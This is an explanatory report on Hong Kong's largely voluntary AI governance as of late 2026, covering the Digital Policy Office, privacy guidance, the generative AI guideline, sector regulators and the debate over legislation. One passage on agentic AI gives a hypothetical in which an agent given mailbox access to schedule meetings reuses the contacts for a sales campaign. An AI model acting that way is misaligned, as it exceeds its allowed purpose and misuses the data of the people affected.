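# The Digital Policy Office and Hong Kong's approach to AI governance

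## Guidance on top of existing law, 2021 to 2024

Hong Kong has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). As of early December 2026, its government governs AI mainly through voluntary guidance, while older statutes on matters such as personal data also apply to AI. A review of those statutes is under way, and 陳 (2026), in *港府公佈多項措施提升AI競爭力及私隱保障*, reported that the government mentioned a new working group to coordinate the governance of AI risks in a reply to lawmakers.

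In 2021, the government's technology office wrote a framework for civil servants, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD), which enforces the city's data protection law, wrote guidance for companies and other organisations. The PCPD extended its guidance in 2024 and again in 2026.

### The Digital Policy Office

The Digital Policy Office (DPO) opened on 25 July 2024. The government formed it by merging the Office of the Government Chief Information Officer, which looked after government computing, with the Efficiency Office, which specialised in redesigning how departments work (Hong Kong Government, 2024). Hong Kong's Chief Executive had announced the plan in the 2023 Policy Address. The DPO answers to the Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau. A Commissioner for Digital Policy heads the office, which has three branches, for digital government, data governance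 and digital infrastructure (Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau, *Digital Policy Office established today*, 2024).

The merger needed no new statute. The government presented it to the Legislative Council, the city's legislature, as a reorganisation of posts and duties in two existing offices. An office created this way gains functions but no power to compel outsiders. The DPO makes policy on digital government, data governance and information technology, and helps departments carry it out. No statute allows it to license AI developers or to fine a private firm for how it uses AI. Its closest equivalent to a licensing role is a voluntary scheme under the Electronic Transactions Ordinance (Cap. 553), in which the Commissioner for Digital Policy recognises firms that vouch for digital signatures.

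The DPO's response to a wave of hacking in autumn 2026 shows how it works in practice. According to 香港政府新聞網's *為中小企提供免費AI保安掃描* (2026), a government news bulletin, the DPO arranged AI security scans, starting in December, for high-risk government systems that face the internet and handle personal data. It also offered small firms and non-governmental organisations a similar one-time scan free of charge, aiming to reach about 3,000 organisations in three months. The cost is modest, at roughly HK$600,000 for every 500 scans, according to 李's *香港连续发生数十起黑客攻击致用户资料外泄事件，特区政府拟设强制通报及罚款机制* (2026). The DPO can arrange scans across departments because it is part of the same government, but companies have to apply for them.

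### What "non-statutory" means

An ordinance is a Hong Kong statute, cited by chapter number (Cap.). The Legislative Council passes it, the Chief Executive signs it, and the courts enforce it. Non-statutory guidance is official advice that creates no legal duty and carries no penalty of its own, though a firm that disregards it may still break an ordinance by the same act.

Under the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance (Cap. 486), or PDPO, the Privacy Commissioner can issue codes of practice, which are stronger than guidance but weaker than legislation. Breaking a code is not an offence, but in legal proceedings it can count as proof of a breach of the ordinance unless the organisation shows that it complied in some other way. The Commissioner has issued codes on identity card numbers, consumer credit data and human resource management, but has chosen to issue only guidance on AI.

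The government's Ethical Artificial Intelligence Framework of 2021 is also guidance. The Office of the Government Chief Information Officer wrote it to help government bureaux and departments plan, design and run computing projects that use AI or big data analytics. It combines twelve ethical principles, including fairness, human oversight and transparency, with working practices and an impact assessment for project teams to complete. Much of this suited any large organisation, so the office later removed the government-specific terms and published a version for general reference. A department that deviates from the internal version can expect questions from its superiors, but a company can stop using the public version without explaining why to anyone. The DPO inherited both versions, and in 2025 it added a separate guideline on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio,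 video or code from instructions.

### The Model Framework of 2024

The Privacy Commissioner's work on AI started in August 2021 with the *Guidance on the Ethical Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The guidance is based on three values (being respectful, beneficial and fair) and seven principles: accountability, human oversight, transparency and interpretability, data privacy, fairness, beneficial AI, and reliability, robustness and security. It was mainly for organisations that both develop and use AI systems.

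By 2024, many organisations were buying AI instead of building it, which divides responsibility between the buyer, the vendor and the developer of the underlying model. The PCPD's *Artificial Intelligence: Model Personal Data Protection Framework* (June 2024), usually known as the Model Framework, covers any organisation, public or private, that gets AI from a third party and handles personal data in customising or operating it. It applies to both generative and predictive AI. It keeps the values and principles of the 2021 guidance unchanged, and the Commissioner still refers organisations that build their own models to that guidance.

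The recommendations fall into four areas:

- **Strategy and governance.** Top management should decide what AI is for in the organisation, which uses are off limits, and what suppliers must promise on privacy and security. A senior executive should lead an AI governance committee that reports to the board. Staff need training, above all the human reviewers, who should have real authority to veto what a system recommends.
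- **Risk assessment and human oversight.** A team from across the organisation should assess each system at procurement and again after any significant update. It should look at the volume, sensitivity, quality and security of the data, and at how likely, how severe and how lasting any harm to people would be.
- **Customisation, implementation and management.** Organisations should use as little personal data as the task allows, test the model before launch, watch for declining accuracy afterwards, and keep an incident plan that says who may switch the system off.
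- **Communication.** People should learn that they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious. Where a decision affects them significantly, they should have a way to give feedback, ask for an explanation or request human intervention, and the organisation should consider letting them opt out.

Human oversight is the most developed part. Risk, in the Commissioner's account, comes from the use more than from the technology. Scoring a person's creditworthiness is riskier than choosing which advertisements to show, because a bad score can shut someone out of credit. A generative AI tool for internal translation is less risky than a chatbot that answers customers directly. The higher the risk, the closer a person should stand to the decision:

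| Approach | What people do | Where the Commissioner recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-out-of-the-loop | Nothing at the point of decision; the system acts alone | Minimal or low risk |
| Human-in-command | Oversee the system and step in when necessary | Risk that is not negligible, or cases where closer control is impracticable or too costly |
| Human-in-the-loop | Keep control of the decision itself | High risk |

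The PCPD gives five examples of uses that may carry higher risk: identifying people in real time from biometric data; judging eligibility for welfare or public services; assessing job applicants, rating employees or ending their contracts; evaluating creditworthiness for automated financial decisions; and AI-assisted analysis of medical images or AI-assisted therapies. The list resembles the high-risk categories in the European Union's AI Act, but in Hong Kong each organisation rates its own systems and the rating has no legal consequence. An organisation may also choose the middle level of human oversight if keeping a person in the loop is not "cost-effective or practicable", which is a wide exception for a firm that bought AI to save on staff. For the remaining check, the organisation judges for itself whether it has reduced the residual risk as far as reasonably practicable and whether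 the benefits significantly outweigh that risk.

The Commissioner acknowledges that the principles can conflict. More data can make a model fairer and more accurate, but the law limits collection to what is necessary. The most accurate models are also often the hardest to explain. An organisation may reasonably prefer a model it can explain when a decision affects a customer's access to a service and staff will have to justify it. The Commissioner advises organisations to make these choices in context and write down their reasons.

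### Where the advice meets the law

An organisation can ignore the whole Model Framework without committing an offence. It cannot ignore the PDPO, which applies to public and private bodies alike, whatever technology they use. At the ordinance's core are six data protection principles:

1. Collect only the personal data that a lawful purpose needs, by fair means, and tell people what it is for.
2. Keep the data accurate, and no longer than necessary.
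3. Get express and voluntary consent before using it for a new, unrelated purpose.
4. Protect it against unauthorised access, loss or misuse.
5. Be open about policies and practices.
6. Let people see and correct their own data.

Much of the Model Framework applies these principles to AI. It mostly uses "must" for duties under the PDPO and "should" for the Commissioner's advice. In one of its examples, a fashion retailer customises a chatbot to recommend clothes. The retailer may need the purchase and browsing histories of different groups of customers, but it does not need their names or contact details. Feeding in the names anyway would go against a recommendation, which is not an offence. But if customers gave those details only for parcel delivery and did not agree to any other use, the retailer has probably also breached the third principle. Failing to set up an AI governance committee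 would not in itself breach the PDPO, because the committee is only a recommendation.

Even a breach of a principle is not in itself a crime. The Commissioner can investigate, on a complaint or on her own initiative, and then serve an enforcement notice ordering the organisation to remedy the breach. Disobeying the notice is an offence, with a maximum penalty on first conviction of a HK$50,000 fine and two years in prison, plus HK$1,000 for each day the offence continues. The fines double for repeat offenders. Under the PDPO, some conduct is an offence even without an enforcement notice and carries heavier penalties. Doxxing, which means disclosing someone's personal data without consent and either intending to cause harm or being reckless about it, can bring a fine of HK$1 million and five years in prison. Since 2021 the Commissioner has been able to prosecute the less serious doxxing cases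 herself, while other prosecutions go through the police and the Department of Justice. People who suffer damage from a breach can also sue for compensation.

Many cases end without an enforcement notice. In August 2026 the PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner’s Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases* (2026) described three domestic helpers who had given their employers' names, addresses and telephone numbers to lenders. The Commissioner found that all three had breached the third principle and sent them warning letters. These cases involved individuals and had no connection to AI, but a company that misused data through a chatbot would face the same process of investigation, finding and remedy. A HK$50,000 fine that applies only after a company defies an order is a weak deterrent for a large firm, which probably worries more about publicity.

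The government now proposes to change this. On 30 November 2026 it announced amendments to the PDPO as part of an 18-point response to the hacking. The 香港政府新聞網 bulletin gives the Commissioner's figures: 339 notifications of data breaches from January to 29 November, against 225 in the same period of 2025, and 165 of them involved hacking, up from 76. Notification is voluntary today, so the true numbers are likely higher. At present, too, the law reaches data processors, the contractors who handle data on another organisation's behalf, only through their clients, as 李 explained. Many AI suppliers are in that position. The amendments would:

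- oblige organisations and their contractors to report a breach within a fixed time and to tell the people affected;
- require organisations to have a policy on how long they keep personal data;
- bring data processors directly under the Commissioner;
- let the Commissioner impose administrative fines, without a criminal conviction.

None of this is law yet. The Commissioner and the responsible bureau will consult the Legislative Council's constitutional affairs panel on 21 December 2026, according to 香港政府新聞網's *18項強化網絡安全措施陸續推出* (2026), and as of 5 December there was no bill. The reporting deadline is also undecided. 陳 (2026) reported in *吳傑莊倡強制通報資料外洩限72小時* that the lawmaker Johnny Ng wants a 72-hour limit and graded penalties. The timetable warrants caution because the government took a very similar list to lawmakers in January 2020, and the legislature has enacted only the part on doxxing,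 in 2021.

### What the Commissioner's checks found

Three rounds of compliance checks offer some evidence of how organisations behave under this arrangement. The newest ran from January to May 2026. The PCPD's *The Privacy Commissioner’s Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2026) reports that 57 of the 60 used AI in their daily work, and that 24 of those collected or used personal data through it. Most of the detailed findings concern these 24:

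- All 24 carried out risk assessments and had security measures in place, and 23 tested their systems before launch.
- 19 did a privacy impact assessment beforehand, and 19 had a governance structure for AI, such as a committee or a designated officer.
- 19 kept a human in the loop. The other five used the human-in-command approach.
- All 24 let staff use generative AI at work, but only 17 had internal rules for it.
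- Seven mentioned AI tools in the statements they give people when collecting their data.
- 15 had consulted the Commissioner's guidance on AI, and seven more planned to.

The 2025 round covered 60 organisations, and the PCPD reported that 48 of them used AI. The round ran from February to May, according to Ng's *Half of Hong Kong organisations audited by watchdog collect personal data*. The first round, which ended in February 2024, was smaller.

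| Round | Organisations checked | Used AI | Handled personal data through AI | Breaches of the PDPO found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 to February 2024 | 28 | 21 (75%) | 10 | None |
| February to May 2025 | 60 | 48 (80%) | 24 | None |
| January to May 2026 | 60 | 57 (95%) | 24 | None |

The growth in use is plausible, but the rounds are not directly comparable. In 2026 the Commissioner added accounting, catering, innovation and technology, logistics and property management to the sectors covered. In the PCPD's breakdown of the 60 organisations, the largest groups were education, with nine, and medical services, with eight. Six were government departments. Half of the organisations had more than 500 employees, although nearly all businesses in Hong Kong are small. Small changes also look large when expressed as percentages. The share conducting regular audits rose by 17 percentage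 points between 2025 and 2026, which is only four more organisations out of 24.

It is harder to tell whether the guidance itself changes behaviour. Every organisation that consulted the Model Framework kept a human in the loop, up from about 83% the year before. That fits the view that the advice works, but careful organisations are also the ones most likely to read it. The finding of no breaches may mean that large organisations handle personal data well when they use AI, or that a compliance check, which reviews practices, seldom uncovers the failures that a complaint or a hack brings to light. The transparency result is the most doubtful. Only seven of the 24 told people about AI when collecting their data, the same number as in 2025. The Commissioner still found no breach, because organisations must state the purpose of collection but need not mention the tool.

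### Guidance on AI agents

The 2026 checks already included advice on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The PCPD told organisations to give an agent only the minimum access its task requires, to download it from official channels, and to be careful with add-ons. On 25 August 2026 the Commissioner published fuller guidance, *Protecting Personal Data Privacy in the Use of Agentic AI*, with the DPO as a supporting organisation. The PCPD drew on security guidelines for agents that a mainland Chinese standards committee had issued the month before, and on guidance from other jurisdictions.

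Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which answers questions, an agent can manage a person's email, make reservations and process payments, so it needs access to accounts full of other people's data. The Commissioner identifies this extensive access as a risk, along with inaccurate data and "function creep", in which data given for one purpose is used for another. Suppose an office lets an agent read its mailbox to arrange meetings, and the agent starts using the contacts it finds there for a sales campaign. The office would be responsible under the third data protection principle, even though no employee decided to use the contacts that way.

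The guidance's nine recommendations include restricting the information and systems that an agent may access for a given purpose, disclosing in privacy statements that agents process personal data, using human review and other methods to catch invented or inaccurate details, and limiting how long data stays in the system. The guidance supplements the Model Framework, which still applies to agents, and neither document is statutory. The framework's scale of human oversight does not fit agents well. Keeping a human in the loop is simple when a system produces one recommendation at a time, such as whether to grant a loan. But an agent may take dozens of small steps before anyone sees a result, and a firm that had to approve each step would lose most of the benefit of using one.

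## The generative AI guideline of 2025 and how it fits with other rules

The Digital Policy Office's *Hong Kong Generative Artificial Intelligence Technical and Application Guideline* (2025) is the government's main advice on generative AI for people outside its own departments. The DPO issued it on 15 April 2025 and revised it as version 1.1 in December 2025. It is not legally binding. It explains how the technology works and where it fails, and gives separate advice to model developers, service providers and users.

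### How the DPO made it

The DPO commissioned the Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center (HKGAI) to research and draft the guideline. HKGAI opened in 2023 with money from InnoHK, a public research programme, and builds large language models suited to Hong Kong's culture and languages. According to the DPO's announcement, HKGAI drew on its own development work and on industry feedback, and the DPO considered its recommendations before issuing the guideline. The three lead authors, Sirui Han, Yike Guo and Hongying Huang, also hold posts at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where Guo is provost.

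The arrangement brought in technical knowledge, but it also meant a model developer drafted the advice for developers. Even so, the guideline is not obviously lenient. For example, it recommends that developers undergo independent audits from the development stage onwards.

Press coverage of the April text gives some idea of what changed in December. Marketing-Interactive's *Policy office*, a trade news report from April 2025, contains long passages that match version 1.1 almost word for word. In those passages, "regulatory approach" has become "governance approach", "regulatory intensity" has become "governance intensity", and the "minimal regulatory burden" faced by low-risk applications has become "minimal risks". The measures themselves are the same. The table of risk tiers in the Digital Policy Office's *AI Governance in Hong Kong* (2026), a January presentation, still had a column headed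 "Regulatory Strategy". By May, the heading was "Governance Strategy" in *Pragmatic Approach in AI Governance*, a slide deck by the acting commissioner, Cheung (2026).

The new wording suits a voluntary document better, but the table still contains measures that only a law could impose.

### What it asks of each group

Technology developers create, train and maintain the underlying models. Service providers turn a model into a product for customers, and service users are the people and organisations that use it. The law firm DLA Piper's *Hong Kong released GenAI Technical and Application Guideline* (2025) points out that an organisation can have more than one role. The boundaries between roles are also loose, since the Guideline's introduction counts those who commission a system as developers, but a later table of roles leaves them out.

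Under the guideline, developers should have teams for data, algorithm engineering, quality control and compliance. They should check that training data is lawful and balanced, test models against attacks, and disclose the data's sources where feasible. High-risk content, such as deepfakes (AI-made images, recordings or videos that falsely show a real person) and images of identity documents, should carry watermarks or embedded codes that can't be removed. This is hard to achieve because ordinary editing can damage a watermark.

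Under the guideline, service providers should choose models that comply with Hong Kong law and make sure their systems do not produce illegal or inappropriate content. DLA Piper saw a parallel between this advice and mainland China's rules. Providers should also label generated images and videos, let users refuse to have their data used for training, run a small pilot before a full launch, and hire independent auditors. Their risk assessments should cover the data, the model, the setting where people will use it, and the staff and suppliers who keep it running.

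Under the Guideline, users should check a system's output, keep sensitive personal data out of the system and disclose when AI has helped to make something. Employers should write an internal policy. The Guideline's advice on that policy draws on a PCPD checklist of March 2025, which covers topics including permitted tools, permitted inputs and what to do after a data breach.

The Guideline places responsibility for mistakes on different parties in different passages. Its advice to developers makes developers and providers, "not users", responsible for accuracy, but its advice to users makes whoever disseminates AI content ultimately responsible for it. If a travel agency published a visa rule that a chatbot invented, both passages would apply, and the Guideline provides no way to divide the blame. If a customer sued, a court would decide the case under contract and negligence law.

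All three groups should assess their plans against five dimensions of governance:

1. Personal data privacy, from collection to correction.
2. Intellectual property, including the use of copyright works to train models.
3. Crime prevention, including fraud with deepfakes.
4. Reliability and trustworthiness, which includes being able to trace who is responsible for a false or biased output.
5. System security, including protection against data poisoning, in which attackers tamper with the training data.

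The Guideline also has five principles: compliance with laws and regulations; security and transparency; accuracy and reliability; fairness and objectivity; and practicality and efficiency. DLA Piper singled out the last as a point of interest. That principle gives developers and providers a responsibility to keep making the technology more useful and to find new applications for it, which is closer to industrial policy than to risk control.

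### The four risk tiers

The Guideline sorts AI systems by the harm they could do:

| Tier | Definition and examples | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | "Existential threats", such as uses that cause harm or affect human safety, and subliminal manipulation | Full prohibition; legal liability for development or deployment |
| High risk | Critical infrastructure systems, such as healthcare diagnostics and autonomous vehicles | Conformity assessments; a human in the loop; real-time monitoring |
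| Limited risk | Moderate impact on society, such as recruitment tools and educational AI | Transparency obligations; a way for users to opt out; annual compliance audits |
| Low risk | Minimal risk, such as spam filters and creative tools | Self-certification |

A conformity assessment is a check that a product meets set requirements. The Guideline does not name a body to carry it out or a standard to apply, or explain what a firm should do with its self-certification. Some of the examples are odd for a document about generative AI, since spam filters and autonomous vehicles mostly rely on other kinds of AI. The tiers resemble those of the European Union's AI Act, which covers AI in general.

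They also fit poorly with the Privacy Commissioner's advice. The Model Framework lists the assessment of job applicants among uses that may carry higher risk, and it recommends keeping a human in the loop for those uses. The Guideline classes recruitment tools as only a limited risk, and its measures for that tier do not include a human in the loop. Employers would be wise to follow the Model Framework, which is stricter on this point.

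### Which measures have a law behind them

Hong Kong has no ban on dangerous AI systems, although Marketing-Interactive's report interpreted the top tier as the DPO urging the government to impose one. The city's criminal law applies to what people do with AI, whatever the system's tier. Someone who uses a deepfake to trick a company into a payment commits fraud under the Theft Ordinance (Cap. 210), and the Control of Obscene and Indecent Articles Ordinance (Cap. 390) applies to obscene material whether or not AI made it. These offences apply to the person who commits the fraud or publishes the material, and usually not to a developer who only built the tool, so the Guideline's "legal liability for development" goes well beyond existing law.

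The rules for high-risk systems depend on the product. Autonomous vehicles are covered by legislation, the Road Traffic (Autonomous Vehicles) Regulation (Cap. 374AA). Since March 2024, it has required a licence for any firm that wants to run a trial, a certificate for each vehicle, and a backup operator who is ready to take over. These requirements are close to the Guideline's full list of measures. The rules for healthcare diagnostics are weaker. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Hong Kong*, a law firm's guide, cites a Department of Health technical reference for makers who want to list an AI medical device with the department, but the listing system is administrative and not a statute.

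The measures for limited risk have the least support:

- **Transparency.** The PDPO does not oblige organisations to tell people that AI will process their data.
- **Opting out.** People can tell a company to stop using their personal data for direct marketing. The PDPO gives them no general right to refuse AI.
- **Annual audits.** No ordinance requires them for recruitment or educational tools. The nearest equivalent is the Protection of Critical Infrastructures (Computer Systems) Ordinance (Cap. 653), in force since January 2026, under which designated operators must assess their security risks every year and arrange an audit every two years. It deals with the security of computer systems, and a biased or inaccurate model could pass.

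Self-certification needs no statute, although a firm that advertised a false certificate to consumers could breach the Trade Descriptions Ordinance (Cap. 362).

Guidance may still gain some legal weight indirectly. Wu and Fu, both practising lawyers, predict in *Hong Kong’s emerging AI governance framework* that regulators, business partners and possibly courts will increasingly treat the government's AI guidance as a measure of reasonable conduct. A claimant in a negligence case could then point to a missing audit as evidence of carelessness. Wu and Fu cite no case in which this has happened.

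### The Guideline's case for guidance

An appendix explains why Hong Kong prefers voluntary guidance to a new law. According to the appendix, existing law already covers some of the core issues. It calls the PDPO "sufficient" for privacy disputes over the use of personal data in AI, and notes the government's proposal for a copyright exception that would allow computer analysis of protected works. It adds that Hong Kong has mature industry regulators, which can set requirements for the services and risks in their own sectors. It argues that excessive regulation would make the city less attractive to investors and innovators, while voluntary guidance keeps policy flexible. It cites Singapore and Japan as other places that use non-binding frameworks.

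The claim about existing law is weaker now than when HKGAI wrote it, because the government's November 2026 proposals to amend the PDPO imply that the ordinance has gaps, including for AI suppliers. The argument about regulators is strongest in finance and weaker in tourism, retail and logistics, which each get one paragraph of advice in the Guideline. The investment argument is plausible, but the appendix gives no figures to support it. Lawyers' first reactions differed in emphasis. DLA Piper welcomed a light touch that suits business, while Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *HK releases guideline concerning generative AI* (2025) accepted the benefits of soft law but left open whether Hong Kong would eventually need new statutes.

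Flexibility is easier to test, because the DPO promised regular updates and can revise the Guideline without going to the legislature. Version 1.1 came eight months after the April original. It still gives GPT-4o, o1 and o1-mini as examples of the models behind ChatGPT, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025. The passage on mathematics is more outdated. It describes generative AI as weak at mathematical logic and prone to errors even in counting, but in 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades. The passage is also inconsistent with an earlier chapter, which lists mathematical proofs among the things generative AI can help with.

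The old model names matter little, since most of the advice would be the same with new ones. A more serious problem is that Version 1.1 describes AI agents in one paragraph and makes no recommendations specific to them. The Privacy Commissioner's guidance of August 2026 has since filled part of that gap.

### What the sector regulators add

The Judiciary and the financial regulators have their own documents. The Judiciary's 2024 guidelines apply to judges and court staff, who may not delegate judicial decisions to AI. The Guideline separately advises lawyers that AI output should cite the original legal texts and that a legal professional should review it before use.

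In October 2024, Hong Kong's government set out its overall policy on AI in finance, a "dual-track" approach of promoting AI while dealing with its risks (HKSAR Government, 2024). The following month, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which regulates brokers and fund managers, issued a circular on generative AI language models. Under the circular, investment recommendations, advice and research are high-risk uses, and the SFC expects a person to review the output. In September 2026 the SFC was considering further guidance on AI agents, as 陳 reported.

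The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks and is the city's de facto central bank, has been the most active. It issued general principles on AI in 2019 and added guidance on customer-facing generative AI in August 2024. On 15 October 2026 it published a framework named "ART", for accountability, resilience and trust, according to 第一财经's *香港金管局公布“ART”框架 推动银行业负责任应用人工智能* (2026). It also runs a sandbox, a controlled setting where banks can test generative AI before offering it to the public. In March 2026 the HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA's *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026) announced that the sandbox would expand to firms across banking, securities, insurance and pensions.

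### Example: a bank launches a chatbot

Suppose a Hong Kong bank adds a chatbot to its mobile app, using a model supplied by an outside vendor. The chatbot answers questions about fees, looks up card transactions and suggests loans.

The PDPO's data protection principles apply first, because the chatbot handles personal data. The bank must, for example, delete chat records it no longer needs. It must also require the vendor, by contract or other means, to protect the data. Training the model on old customer emails is probably a new purpose, for which the bank needs consent. Direct marketing rules may also apply when the chatbot suggests a loan to a particular customer.

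Under the Model Framework, the bank should tell customers they are talking to AI and match human oversight to the task. Staff could supervise a chatbot that explains fees, stepping in when necessary, but a person should control the decision if the system assesses someone's creditworthiness.

Under the Guideline, the bank is a service provider, and arguably also a developer if it commissioned the system. It has to choose its own risk tier because the table does not mention customer service chatbots. "Limited risk" seems the natural choice, which would mean transparency, an opt-out and a yearly audit. But the Guideline's separate advice for finance is that, if possible, customers should knowingly opt in to generative AI and be able to stop using it at any time.

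The HKMA takes a different approach in *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a circular to all the institutions it authorises. It expects banks to let customers opt out, as far as practicable, during the early stage of deployment. A bank that cannot offer this should let customers request a review of the AI's decisions. Other measures with the same effect as an opt-out are acceptable. The Guideline notes the difference and summarises the circular directly after its own recommendation, but does not specify which a bank should follow.

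With an opt-in, the app sends a customer's question to a member of staff unless the customer has chosen the chatbot, while with an opt-out, the chatbot answers unless the customer asks for a person. Many people never change a default setting, so an opt-out would send far more conversations to the AI and save the bank more money. A bank could satisfy both recommendations by making the chatbot opt-in and letting customers leave it at any time, but a bank that wants the cheaper opt-out can cite its own supervisor's circular to justify it.

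| Source | The customer's choice | If the bank ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| PDPO | Consent to new uses of personal data; refusal of direct marketing | Investigation, and possibly an enforcement notice, prosecution or a claim for compensation |
| Model Framework | An opt-out that the bank should consider where AI affects people significantly | No penalty of its own |
| Guideline | An opt-in where possible, with the ability to stop at any time | No penalty of its own |
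| HKMA circular | An opt-out where practicable, or else a review | Questions from the bank's supervisor |

Under the circular, the board and senior management also remain accountable for all the chatbot's decisions. They should define its scope, so that a tool for explaining fees does not end up giving investment advice, and an appropriate committee should consider its effects on customers. At first, the bank should keep a human in the loop to ensure answers are accurate and not misleading. Human review is awkward for a chatbot, whose appeal is its instant replies, and this may be one reason most banks were still using generative AI for internal work when the HKMA wrote the circular. The bank should also check for unfair bias and tell customers that it uses generative AI, for what purpose and with what limitations.

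### Why the HKMA's circular carries more weight

The circular is not legislation, and departing from it is not in itself an offence. Shen's *Hong Kong issues generative AI guidelines to banks to avoid bias* placed it among the regulators' "non-binding" guidelines. But a bank needs the HKMA's authorisation to operate. Under the Banking Ordinance (Cap. 155), the HKMA can examine a bank, demand information, attach conditions to its authorisation and refuse to approve a new director or chief executive. A bank that disregards a circular gives the HKMA reason to doubt its controls in general. The DPO has no comparable powers over banks.

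The HKMA's work on money laundering shows the difference. In September 2024 it required banks with significant operations in Hong Kong to study whether AI could help them detect money laundering and terrorist financing, and to submit the results (Gibson Dunn, 2024). By June 2026 these banks had submitted implementation plans, and the HKMA (2026) told them to keep the plans under review and report progress when asked.

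The HKMA also meets banks often. *Banking Stability*, its annual review of supervision, reports 38 meetings with bank boards, board committees or independent directors, and 39 joint meetings with banks and their external auditors. These meetings were not specifically about AI, but they give the HKMA regular chances to ask about a chatbot.

The circular also gives some of this weight to the Privacy Commissioner's guidance. The HKMA expects banks that handle personal data with generative AI to comply with the PDPO and to "pay due regard" to the Commissioner's recommendations, and it names the Model Framework. This gives banks a practical reason, which retailers lack, to follow the framework. The circular predates the DPO's Guideline and does not mention it.

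Large banks can more easily afford the staff and expertise needed to follow a supervisor's expectations. According to Lai (2026), in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, the industry welcomed a further HKMA paper in November 2026 as supportive of AI agents, but smaller banks could find model governance difficult. 陳 reported that the HKMA is developing a toolkit to help banks judge whether a particular use of AI is reliable, with the Bank for International Settlements' innovation hub, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Saudi central bank. The HKMA hopes to offer it to banks in early 2027.

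## The debate over AI legislation and the government's change of course in 2026

In 2024 and 2025 the government usually answered calls for an AI law by saying that existing law already applied. Replying in June 2024 to a lawmaker's question about deepfake fraud, the Secretary for Security, Chris Tang, argued that most laws against crime in the physical world also apply online. Fraud, for instance, carries a maximum of 14 years in prison whether or not it involves AI. On this view, guidance only has to cover careless or unfair uses of AI that no statute prohibits.

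The argument works well for fraud. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, paid out about HK$200 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. The hard part was finding the culprits and the money, which a new offence would not have made easier.

### What each side wanted

An opinion article in China Daily (2025) called for legislation, arguing that regulation could make companies store personal data securely and that sector-specific rules could prevent bias in hiring, lending and access to public resources. Because a law would take time, it recommended that private firms adopt principles based on the DPO's ethical framework in the meantime. These principles would still be voluntary, and the firms most likely to treat people unfairly would have the least reason to adopt them.

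Existing law has gaps in hiring. An employer whose software rejects women because of their sex breaches the Sex Discrimination Ordinance (Cap. 480), whether or not the software uses AI. The problem specific to AI is that an applicant may never learn that a machine screened her, and will then struggle to bring a claim. A more general gap is that Hong Kong has no law against age discrimination, so there may be no claim at all if the software favours younger applicants.

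Some lawmakers wanted protection for a person's likeness. In July 2026 one asked whether the government would legislate against using AI to fake content about a person without consent, according to the news agency 香港中通社. Such a right would go well beyond pornography and fraud. It could cover fake product endorsements, for example, and would probably need exceptions for satire and news.

The arguments against a general AI law, like those in the Guideline's appendix, are that it would limit flexibility and discourage investment. In an April 2026 speech, the Digital Policy Office (2026) rejected "stringent, one-size-fits-all regulation" in favour of a flexible, risk-based framework. A single set of duties would be too strict for a translation tool or too lenient for a medical one. Supporters of legislation can reply that a statute may also set different duties for different risks, and that flexible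 advice does nothing to stop people who intend to cause harm.

The Secretary for Justice, Paul Lam, has since made a version of that second point. In an interview in the newspaper 星島日報 on 23 June 2026, he argued that uncontrolled abuses, such as deepfake scams and pornography, would make the public needlessly afraid of AI and hold back its development. If he is right, some regulation would help the industry, and the investment argument applies only to laws that burden ordinary business.

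### The University of Hong Kong case

In July 2025 three women alleged on Instagram that a law student at the University of Hong Kong had taken photographs from women's social media accounts, used free online AI tools to turn them into pornographic images, and kept about 700 of these on his laptop in folders labelled with the names of the women pictured. They put the number of women at 20 to 30. A friend of his had found the folders that February. The university had sent him a warning letter and told him to apologise, which the three women considered far too little.

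The allegation concerned making and keeping the images. That mattered, because the most relevant offence applies to publication:

| Law | What it prohibits | Does it cover privately making such images of adults? |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes Ordinance (Cap. 200), intimate images offence of 2021 | Publishing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to; this includes altered images | No |
| Crimes Ordinance, access to a computer with dishonest intent | Using someone else's computer for certain criminal or dishonest purposes | Doubtful |
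| PDPO, doxxing offences | Disclosing personal data without consent, with intent to harm or recklessness | No |
| Prevention of Child Pornography Ordinance (Cap. 579) | Making or possessing pornographic depictions of children, including computer-generated ones | No |

The second row is doubtful because the Court of Final Appeal ruled in 2019 that the offence does not apply when people use only their own computers. An online AI tool runs on someone else's computer, so a prosecutor might still try the charge, but it would be an awkward substitute for an offence about sexual images. The last row shows that the legislature can criminalise making and possession, as it has for images of children but not for images of adults.

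The Privacy Commissioner opened a criminal investigation on 15 July 2025. Using someone's holiday photographs to make pornography looks like a breach of the third data protection principle, but the breach alone would not be a crime. A suspect could also try to rely on the PDPO's exemption from the principles for data that an individual holds only for personal or recreational purposes.

On the same day, the Chief Executive, John Lee, repeated that most of Hong Kong's laws apply to the internet and added that the government would study practice elsewhere. His first point was true in general but of little use to the women because, if their account is accurate, the student did something seriously harmful that no offence clearly covered.

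The gap is narrow, though, and the legislature could close it by extending the 2021 offence to cover creation, without passing a general AI law. A law that imposed duties on developers and providers might not apply to private individuals at all, although it could make the tools harder to find. The case is therefore strong evidence that existing law is insufficient, but weaker evidence that Hong Kong needs a general AI act.

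### From March to December 2026

The change of course began two months after the case became public. In his September 2025 Policy Address, Lee announced an inter-departmental working group to review the legislation that wider use of AI would need. Almost six months later, on 6 March 2026, Lam convened a meeting to set up the group. Four days after that, the Financial Secretary, Paul Chan, told a technology forum that the government had begun work on new frameworks for AI governance, including in finance (China Daily, 2026).

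Both men paired this with support for AI. According to the government bulletin *Driving AI industrialisation, health tech* (2026), a new AI research institute in Chan's February budget was to promote the industry and advise on how to regulate it. On 10 June, 香港商報's *林定國：政府應為AI發展營造良好環境 研改善AI法律配套* (2026) reported in its headline that Lam wanted a good environment for AI and was studying improvements to the law.

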